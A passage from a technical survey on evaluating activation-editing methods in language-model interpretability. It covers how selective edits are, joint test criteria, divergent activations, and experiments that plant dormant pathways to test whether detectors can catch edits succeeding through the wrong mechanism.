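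Selectivity can also be high because the bystander concept doesn't vary in the test data, in which case it isn't evidence that the edit left the bystander unchanged. Khorasani and colleagues ran further tests on CausalGym, a collection of paired sentences for grammatical phenomena, with the type of the most recent preposition as the bystander. In one set, where a relative clause separates a reflexive pronoun from its subject, all four methods had a selectivity of exactly 1 in both models. The sentences in that set may contain no prepositions at all, in which case the bystander label would be the same for every sentence.

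### Asking the network about other attributes

A researcher can ask the network about the bystanders instead of using validation probes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this with things that have several known attributes. They include 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The others are Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

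Suppose a researcher has found a component that seems to represent a city's continent. The recipient prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", and the edit takes this component from a prompt about Tokyo. The answer should change to "Asia". The researcher then makes the same edit while the network completes "People in Paris speak", and the answer should remain "French". This gives two scores:

cause = share of questions about the target attribute answered with the donor's value

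isolation = share of questions about other attributes still answered with the recipient's value

The disentanglement score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. Huang and colleagues generally kept only questions that the model answered correctly, so an edit that does nothing should have a cause score near 0%, an isolation score near 100% and an average of about 50%. An edit that replaced every attribute perfectly would also score 50%. The results for Llama-2-7B are percentages, and they come from tests on entities or prompts that were not used to train the method.

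| What the edit replaces | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The full activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Directions from alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Directions from alignment search, also trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The autoencoder features did slightly worse than making no edit. Ordinary alignment search, which trains only for the desired change, did better but still changed other attributes. For example, editing its continent component also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Adding the isolation questions to the training reduced most of these side effects. Using more dimensions generally raised the cause score and lowered isolation, much as stronger edits in BERT were more complete but less selective.

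All five methods that used labelled data had trouble separating latitude from longitude and country from language. The overlap between country and language may not be leakage. If the network derives a city's language from its country, changing the country should change the language. Gurnee and colleagues counted this as a success when they replaced "France" with "China" and the model's answers about the language and continent changed to match. In RAVEL, the same changes would lower the isolation score.

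The two tests support different claims because Gurnee and colleagues asked whether several computations use one concept of a country, while Huang and colleagues asked whether the network stores a city's attributes separately. A researcher should decide in advance which answers should change with the edited concept. If the edit changes Paris's country from France to Japan, a change of continent could be either leakage or a correct inference. Choosing Germany as the donor reduces this ambiguity, since the continent should stay the same under either account, though the language may change.

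Isolation also depends on the layer edited. For the country component, it rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where disentanglement reached its maximum. An edit at an earlier layer may succeed without being selective.

### Benchmarks since RAVEL

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes tests in which the network's answer shows whether an edit was selective. One test checks whether a network answering a multiple-choice question first finds the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. Suppose the recipient's options are A to D and the right answer is D, while the donor's options are W to Z and the right answer is W. An edit that copies only the position should produce "A", the recipient's first letter. An edit that copies the answer should produce "W", and one that has no effect leaves "D". Copying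 the wrong variable therefore gives a recognisably wrong answer.

The table shows how often the edited network gave the predicted answer on this test, which uses school science questions, and on the test for a carried ten in addition problems. The figures are percentages averaged over layers, with the best layer's result in brackets.

| What the edit replaces | Position, Gemma-2 2B | Position, Llama-3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B |
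|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from alignment search | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 64 (81) | 72 (83) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that alignment search performs best and that autoencoder features are no better than neurons. But alignment search doesn't perform best for the carry in Gemma, and for position in Llama's best layer it beats neurons by only two points. The low carry scores may also be due more to a wrong hypothesis than to the methods. If Gemma adds numbers without a separate carry, no choice of directions can isolate one.

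*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the same benchmark, methods that used non-linear functions in training substantially improved the scores for locating variables. This improvement is hard to interpret because part of it may come from computation that the non-linear functions perform themselves.

### Controls and the explanations they exclude

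A high score in any of these tests still needs comparisons. Each of the following controls excludes one rival explanation and leaves others open.

| Control | Explanation it excludes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A random direction of equal size | Any push of that size has the effect | Any direction the network reads might work |
| An unrelated concept's direction of equal size | Any meaningful direction has the effect | The direction may also carry a closely related concept |
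| Questions about bystander properties | The edit changed other properties as well | It may have changed a property nobody asked about |
| Several different uses of the concept | The edit merely promoted one answer | All the answers may come from an unusual pathway |

A random direction is a weak comparison. In an activation with 2,048 entries, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02, so a random edit moves the activation very little along any one direction that the network uses. The direction for an unrelated concept, such as past tense when the test is about plural nouns, is a stricter comparison because the network is more likely to respond to it.

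Neither control would catch the faulty direction from the toy example, (0.8, 0.6, 0), which combines number and animacy. This direction could change the verb even if the random and past-tense directions did not. Only a question about animacy would reveal the problem. The most informative bystanders are the properties that correlated with the concept in the examples used to find the direction.

Papers do not always use "specific" to mean that only one concept changed. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls a set of features specific if matched random or excluded features do not produce the same effect. Meeting this definition shows that the choice of features matters, but not that the features carry only one concept. For example, a set that changed both number and animacy could meet it.

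### Requiring several criteria at once

Reporting the controls separately lets a hypothesis pass one test in one layer and another test somewhere else. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, require all their criteria to hold in the same layer. They looked for autoencoder features that detect ungrammatical sentences, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word. They selected the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences, deleted them, and measured the change in each sentence's log-likelihood. The three criteria were:

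1. Deleting the features makes ungrammatical sentences more likely, and does so more than deleting an equal number of random features.
2. Grammatical sentences change by less than 0.05 and no differently from the random control.
3. The deletion favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones, again more than the control does.

The table gives the number of grammatical phenomena, out of 13, that met each criterion in at least one layer.

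| Criterion | GPT-2 small | Gemma-3 270M | Gemma-3 1B | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| All three in one layer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only one of the four joint passes was statistically significant. Subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 shows what the first criterion would have hidden. Deleting 15 features raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263, while deleting random features lowered it by 0.021. Deleting the 15 features also raised the log-likelihood of grammatical sentences by 0.229. Most of the effect therefore had nothing to do with grammaticality, although the results for ungrammatical sentences alone would suggest that the features detect agreement errors.

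The third criterion is less sound than the other two. Hardy and Padó's formula compares the log-likelihoods of the two sentences after the deletion rather than how much each one changed, so the result depends on which sentence was more likely to begin with. For agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books"), the deletion raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.185 and that of grammatical ones by only 0.046. The deletion still failed the criterion because the grammatical sentences remained more likely. For words such as "ever", which need a negative context, the deletion passed with a score of 3.90, although the random control already scored 3.82. Subtracting one change from the other would directly measure how much the deletion favored one sentence over the other.

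The random sets also contained as many features as the selected set, but those features were not necessarily as active, so deleting them may have disturbed the network less. The hypothesis still fails despite these two flaws, because the second criterion was not met in most cases. The result also applies only to the features that the autoencoders and the selection method found.

These were loss-of-function edits, but the joint test also applies to gain-of-function edits. The edit should produce the behaviour more strongly than control edits of equal size, leave answers that don't depend on the concept unchanged, and affect answers that depend on the concept more than those that don't. It should meet all three conditions in the same layer and at the same strength.

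### Sufficiency and necessity on the same sentences

Combining insertion and removal is most informative when both use the same inputs. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, do this for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1b. Their pairs resemble "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". For each recipient, they take the log-probability of the verb that suits it minus that of the verb that suits the donor, and call the average G. They then calculate

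sufficiency = (G_recipient − G_swapped) / (G_recipient − G_donor)

necessity = (G_recipient − G_ablated) / G_recipient

where G_swapped is the value after copying a component from the donor, and G_ablated is the value after replacing it with its average. Sufficiency is the normalised patching effect under another name, and a necessity of 100% means the ablation leaves no preference.

The reduced mechanism has 18 neurons and one attention head. On new pairs, G was +3.48 for the recipients and −3.48 for the donors. Swapping the whole set changed the recipients' G to −2.29, which covers 5.77 of the 6.96 gap, so its sufficiency was 83%. Ablating the set lowered G to +0.76, which removes 2.72 of the original 3.48, so its necessity was 78%.

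| Edited component | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 18 neurons and the head | 78% | 83% |
| The head alone | 67% | 68% |
| One direction in the head's output | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| The other 255 dimensions of that output | −4.5% | −3.3% |

Necessity and sufficiency are close here. A strong backup would have lowered necessity, and dependence on something outside the circuit would have lowered sufficiency. The last row shows the effect of editing everything else in the head's output. That effect is small on these minimal pairs, which means that almost all the number information in the head lies along one direction.

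The circuit also worked on other sentence structures. On 80 pairs based on sentences from Wikipedia, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82%. Activations from one sentence type could often control the verb in another, but those from very short sentences worked poorly. The circuit failed when an adverb was added.

However, all of these tests end in a verb, so the direction might represent "use a plural verb" rather than "more than one". Yao and colleagues claim only to have traced how number information reaches the verb. A claim about plural number in general would require the same swap to change other answers that depend on number, such as the choice between "itself" and "themselves", without changing the noun's identity.

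## Replacements the network would never produce itself

An edit can change only grammatical number and still produce an activation that no input would. Writing "plural" into the activation for "key" is safe because the network has processed "keys" many times. But "furniture" has no plural, so the same edit creates a combination that rarely occurred in training, and training did little to shape how later layers process it. If the network then outputs "are", it may have done so through a pathway that natural inputs do not use.

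A divergent activation is an edited activation unlike any that natural inputs produce. A wrong-mechanism success is an edit that produces the predicted answer through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Divergence is common and often harmless, so it isn't enough reason to reject a result.

### How two natural activations combine into an unnatural one

Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates must sometimes produce divergent activations. Their simplest case has two coordinates. Suppose the natural activations of one class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. The donor is c + u and the recipient is c + v, where u and v are no longer than r. Taking the first coordinate from the donor and the second from the recipient gives

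ĥ = c + (u_1, v_2)

which lies at a distance of √(u_1² + v_2²) from the centre. Now let u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), so that both points are on the circle at the edge of the disc. The combined point is c + (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2

or about 1.41r, which is outside the disc. Each point had used up its whole allowance in one coordinate, and the swap combined the two extremes. Other swaps are safe. Exchanging the roles of donor and recipient here gives the centre itself. If we pick both points at random from the circle, half of the combinations land outside it.

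If a network's natural activations form a convex set, swapping coordinates between them always gives another natural activation only when that set is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Repeated swaps can combine any values that the coordinates take separately, so all those combinations must already occur naturally. Distributed alignment search rotates the axes before swapping, but the set must then be a box aligned with the rotated axes.

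Copying a whole activation from a donor run puts a vector the network has produced at the edited position. However, the network may never produce that vector together with the recipient run's activations at the other positions.

Grant and colleagues compared edited activations with the natural ones they should resemble, to see how often the two diverge in practice. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other.

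| Method | Activations compared |
|---|---|
| Adding a mean difference | 100 contexts at four token positions, in every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Autoencoder reconstruction | 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model |
| Swapping a learned subspace | 1,000 activations from a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters |

For all three methods, the replacement activations were farther from natural activations than two sets of natural activations were from each other. The autoencoder test changed no features, so its result comes entirely from reconstruction error. These measurements establish that the replacements differ from natural activations, but not that the network responds to the difference, and Grant and colleagues do not treat them as a reason to reject the methods.

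### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some differences cannot affect later layers. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

The vectors that W sends to zero form its null space. Divergence confined to the null space doesn't undermine most claims about what the network computes. The same holds for any change that doesn't affect later layers, such as an increase in a coordinate's magnitude when only its sign affects them.

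Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour after the edit. They illustrate this with a small circuit that sums three units and assigns an input to class A if the total is positive. Each class has two natural activations. The edit adds the mean of class A minus the mean of class B to each class B activation.

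| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the class A activations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edit moves both inputs into class A, so its success rate is 100%. But for the first input, the entire total comes from unit 3, which no natural input activates.

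One remedy is to project the edited activation onto the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. Grant and colleagues do this for the first input, find that the circuit no longer assigns it to class A, and conclude that divergence caused the success. The last row of the table weakens that argument, because the nearest mixture is the class A average, which the circuit does not assign to class A. The second edited input projects to the same average and also fails, although its success came from unit 1, which class A inputs do use. The projection removes the success in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

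A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended circuit with a third class, C, a context signal must exceed 1.25 to move an unedited class B input into class C. After the first edit, 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tested only weak context signals would miss the effect.

### A training penalty for unnatural edits

Grant and colleagues reduce divergence by adding a penalty to the training of a learned subspace. For each edit, they average natural activations that have the values the edit should produce. If t is this average, the new loss is

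L_total = L_swap + ε [½ ‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t)]

L_swap is the usual loss for the predicted answers, cos is cosine similarity, and ε is the penalty weight. In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering the accuracy of the swap.

They also trained a small classifier on artificial activations with two meaningful features. Training the swap with only a version of the penalty, instead of the usual loss, reduced the earth mover's distance along those features from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions it found also worked better on classes left out of that training. Across 30 training runs, those with greater divergence tended to have lower accuracy on such classes (R² = 0.73). However, the runs used three different objectives, so some of that relationship may come from the objectives rather than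 divergence itself.

The penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to remove hidden pathways. Its target can also be a poor choice. In the small circuit above, the target t for class A would be the average in the last row, so an edit that reached it exactly would fail.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

The argument over edits that succeed through the wrong mechanism began with component swaps. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can succeed along a direction that is the sum of two parts, even though swapping either part alone doesn't change the answer. One part is disconnected, meaning it differs between donor and recipient but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but has the same value on both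 inputs. A swap along their sum uses the difference in the disconnected part to change both parts, and the change to the dormant part affects the output.

Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h_1 + 2·h_2 + 1·h_3

The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. Suppose the recipient has x = 1 and the donor has x = 5. Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5. Swapping along (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two units, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second swap changes the output as predicted but leaves the third unit unchanged.

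Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 small, on a task in which the model must name the person who receives a drink. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the name to avoid, and the name mover heads in later layers read that signal. The layer 8 MLP lies between them, but earlier work had found that it contributed little to the task. It turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected from its output. The researchers trained one direction in these hidden values and another in the residual stream, then split each into a connected and a disconnected part. In the residual stream, the connected part is the part that the name movers can read.

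| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden values of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the MLP's activation along one direction had a large effect on the logit difference, while copying the whole activation had a slight opposite effect. This is hard to explain if the MLP normally carries the signal. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed, as one would expect of a direction that the network uses. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers.

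Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that natural activations usually vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part. To show this, they applied the test to the third unit of the copying network, which both sides accept as the right answer. Keeping only the unit's connected part lowered the output from 5 to 1.8, so the unit would fail the test.

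That result depends on whether the connected part is rescaled to length one. Wu and colleagues left it shorter, but the original code rescales it, which gives a different result. The same calculation for the misleading direction shows how useful the test is here.

| Direction | Whole direction | Connected part, not rescaled | Connected part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
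| First two units combined | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the drop larger, but it removes the drop. The test rejects both directions without rescaling and accepts both with it. So they were right that the test fails in this network, though not quite for the reason they gave. The network has only one output, so there is only one connected direction, and every direction's connected part points along it. In GPT-2's MLP, the connected part has up to 768 dimensions, and the test did distinguish the two learned directions there.

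Their criticism of the experiments is mixed. They interpret the 4.2% of flipped answers as a failure to find anything, since the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. They also note that halving a logit difference can barely change the probability, as when it falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average logit difference was about 3.5, which corresponds to odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that difference lowers the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, a substantial change from one direction in one layer.

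The objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also trained directions that made GPT-2 XL give a different location for a landmark. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues point out, such a direction may amount to "return the donor's answer" and should not be expected to reveal how the model recalls facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. The GPT-2 experiment on names did this, testing on new names and sentence templates, so the objection does not undermine its result.

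### Planting a pathway to learn which successes are false

Neither side could check its view directly, because nobody knows which edits succeed for the right reason in a real network. In their September preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoid this problem by adding hidden pathways to pretrained models. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and made 1,405,500 edits in 928 configurations. The two tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

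Each planted unit sits in a layer after the edited one and computes

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input to that layer's MLP at the final token, u is a fixed direction, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The threshold b is slightly above the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is silent on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. An edit that pushes u · x past the threshold switches the unit on. Each configuration has 24 such units, and they come in four families.

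| Family | Where the units write | What is unusual when they are active |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Directly to the scores of output tokens | Units that are normally zero become active |
| Hijack | One existing neuron | That neuron can leave its natural range |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Some of those neurons can leave their natural range |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range | Only the combination of values is new |

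Liu and Chen run every edit twice, once with the planted units on and once with them off. Suppose an edit should change "he" to "she", and the logit difference in favour of "she" is +2 with the units on and −1 with them off. The edit gives the predicted answer only because of the planted pathway, so they label it a wrong-mechanism success.

### Why distance from natural activations does not help

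Liu and Chen tested whether hidden pathways, which may respond to unnatural activations, can be detected by measuring how unnatural the edited activation is. They measured its distance to the nearest natural activation and its distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest ones (local PCA). Among successful edits on the pronoun task, both measures had an area under the ROC curve between 0.21 and 0.46 across all models and families, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

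A score below chance means the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the network's own mechanism often requires a larger edit. On the verb task, the scores were just as poor in GPT-2 and Qwen, and between 0.47 and 0.62 in the Pythia models.

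In the copying network, for example, natural activations all lie on the line (x, 0, x). The genuine swap produced (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 away from that line, and the misleading swap produced (3, 2, 1), which is 2.45 away. The genuine swap is farther from the line because it leaves the first unit at its old value, but that unit doesn't affect the network's output.

Distance looks more useful when failed edits are included, but a researcher interpreting a successful edit needs to compare it with other successes. Over all edits, the two measures scored 0.53 to 0.84 at finding those where the planted units supplied more than half of the decision. Grant and colleagues proposed a check that isolates the unnatural part of an edited activation, adds it to natural inputs and measures whether the output changes. This check did better than distance in many settings but was inconsistent, scoring 0.23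 to 0.87 among successful edits.

### Clamping the later layers to their natural range

The alternative is to look at what happens after the edit. Liu and Chen call their measure hidden-pathway contribution, and it needs no labels:

1. Run natural prompts for each answer, and record the range of every MLP neuron in the layers after the edit, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Make the edit, and note the answer and the logit difference.
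3. Make the same edit again, but hold each later neuron within the range it has on natural prompts with that answer. Work layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the one before.
4. Divide the loss in the logit difference by the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts.

For instance, if an edit gives a logit difference of +5 for the new answer, clamping lowers it to −1, and the natural median is 4, the score is 6/4 = 1.5. A score of 0 means the decision doesn't depend on any neuron outside its range. Null-space divergence always scores 0, because it never reaches the later neurons.

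The table shows results for successful edits on the pronoun task. The last column is for a variant of the test that projects each later layer's activation onto a surface through the 30 nearest natural activations before clamping.

| Model | Planted family | Nearest-neighbour distance | Clamping | Projecting, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Distributed | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Distributed | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
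| Pythia-6.9B | Distributed | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Distributed | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2 small | In-range | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | In-range | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | In-range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | In-range | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Clamping scored 0.82 to 1.00 on both tasks for the silent, hijack and distributed families. High scores are expected here because the planted units have exactly the behavior the test is designed to detect. For example, clamping a silent unit to its natural range switches it off, which is almost the same operation that defines the label. Liu and Chen therefore treat these families as a sanity check.

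The in-range family is the real test, and clamping largely fails it because no single neuron has an unusual value. The projection can detect some abnormal combinations, and it raised the scores in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. It did not work on Qwen's pronoun task, where only six of 24 configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score. Results for single configurations are also unstable. Rerunning one on different hardware reduced its wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

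### Searches that find the planted pathway

Distributed alignment search selects for successful swaps, and nothing in that criterion rules out using a hidden pathway that makes the swap easier. Liu and Chen trained it on models with the silent, hijack and distributed pathways in place. On the pronoun task, the planted units supplied more than half of the decision in 81–100% of its successes. On the verb task, they did so in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. High accuracy on new examples doesn't rule out this problem, because the pathway works on those too.

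Liu and Chen gave each planted unit a strong effect, which made the pathways easy to exploit, so we can't infer from these numbers how often searches go wrong in ordinary models. The experiment does confirm the mechanism that Makelov and colleagues described, in which the search tends to use a shortcut where one exists.

A penalty on the later layers helped in GPT-2. It measures how far those layers' activations are from natural activations with the intended answer, while the earlier penalty from Grant and colleagues acts on the edited activation itself. On the pronoun task, the later-layer penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on the planted units from at least 98.5% to below 5%, and the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

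The penalty did not fix a restricted search, which excludes the direction found in the unmodified model and the main directions in which the activations vary. With most of the genuine signal excluded, the penalised search succeeded less often on the pronoun task, but 92–100% of its remaining successes still came mainly from the planted units.

### What the test finds in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied clamping to the models without planted pathways. They counted the successes that scored above 1, meaning those that lost more than a typical natural logit difference when the later neurons were kept in range. For whole-activation patches, mean differences and ordinary alignment search, these made up at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen.

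A search that excluded only the largest principal component and the known direction still succeeded on 24–33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B, depending on the task. None of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. This fits the view of Wu and colleagues that a genuine signal can extend over many directions, so removing the strongest ones still leaves something useful.

In Qwen, the same search on the verb task produced 154 successes, and 49 of them (32%) scored above 1. Excluding four components gave 47 of 155 (30%). All these cases came from edits at the final token that drove neurons natural inputs do use beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because there is no planted pathway to switch off as a check. If later layers react to the clamping, it can also exaggerate the dependence.

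The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring, because in the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes from the first three families but at most 2.6% from the in-range family. If ordinary models have hidden pathways of that kind, this check would almost always miss them. The check also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can't detect a pathway that runs through attention.

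These rates also don't settle the original dispute, because Liu and Chen edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had reported a faithful direction and expected fewer false ones. Their warning was mainly about the hidden values inside MLPs. Running the clamping test on edits to those hidden values, in an unmodified model, would address the disagreement more directly.

### Steered activations that no prompt produces

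*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves a more general result about steering. If a model has randomly drawn weights and a random vector is added to its activations on one prompt, then with probability one, no other prompt gives exactly the same activation at any token position. The paper extends this result to trained models and to steering vectors computed as mean differences.

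Prompts are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could list them all, and the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space. Shifting one of these points by a random amount will almost certainly give an activation that no prompt produces. A steering vector's success is therefore not evidence that some prompt could put the network in the same state.

But an exact match is a strict requirement. An activation that differs from a natural one by a billionth also matches no prompt, yet the network would behave the same way on both. The theorem applies equally to harmless and pernicious divergence, so it gives no reason to distrust one steering result more than another.

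### Moving an edit back towards natural activations

Some researchers try to repair divergent activations after the edit. Liu and Chen describe a 2026 method by Grace Luo and colleagues, who train a diffusion model on a language model's activations and use it to project steered activations back towards natural ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples, so it can turn an unusual activation into a more typical one. Unlike an average, the result can be close to a specific natural activation.

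Projecting the edited activation onto the nearest typical one may undo part of the edit or add something else. If a researcher writes "plural" into the activation for "furniture", the nearest typical activation might be that of the original singular noun, or it might resemble that of "chairs", which is plural but a different word. Researchers therefore need to measure completeness and selectivity again after the projection.

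Liu and Chen also note that the method, like the distance measures, evaluates an activation only at the site of the edit. In their pronoun-task experiments, edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were already closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. A projection might therefore change the genuine edits more and leave many of the false ones working. To test this, one could apply the projection to edits in a model with planted pathways and count how many successes of each kind remain.
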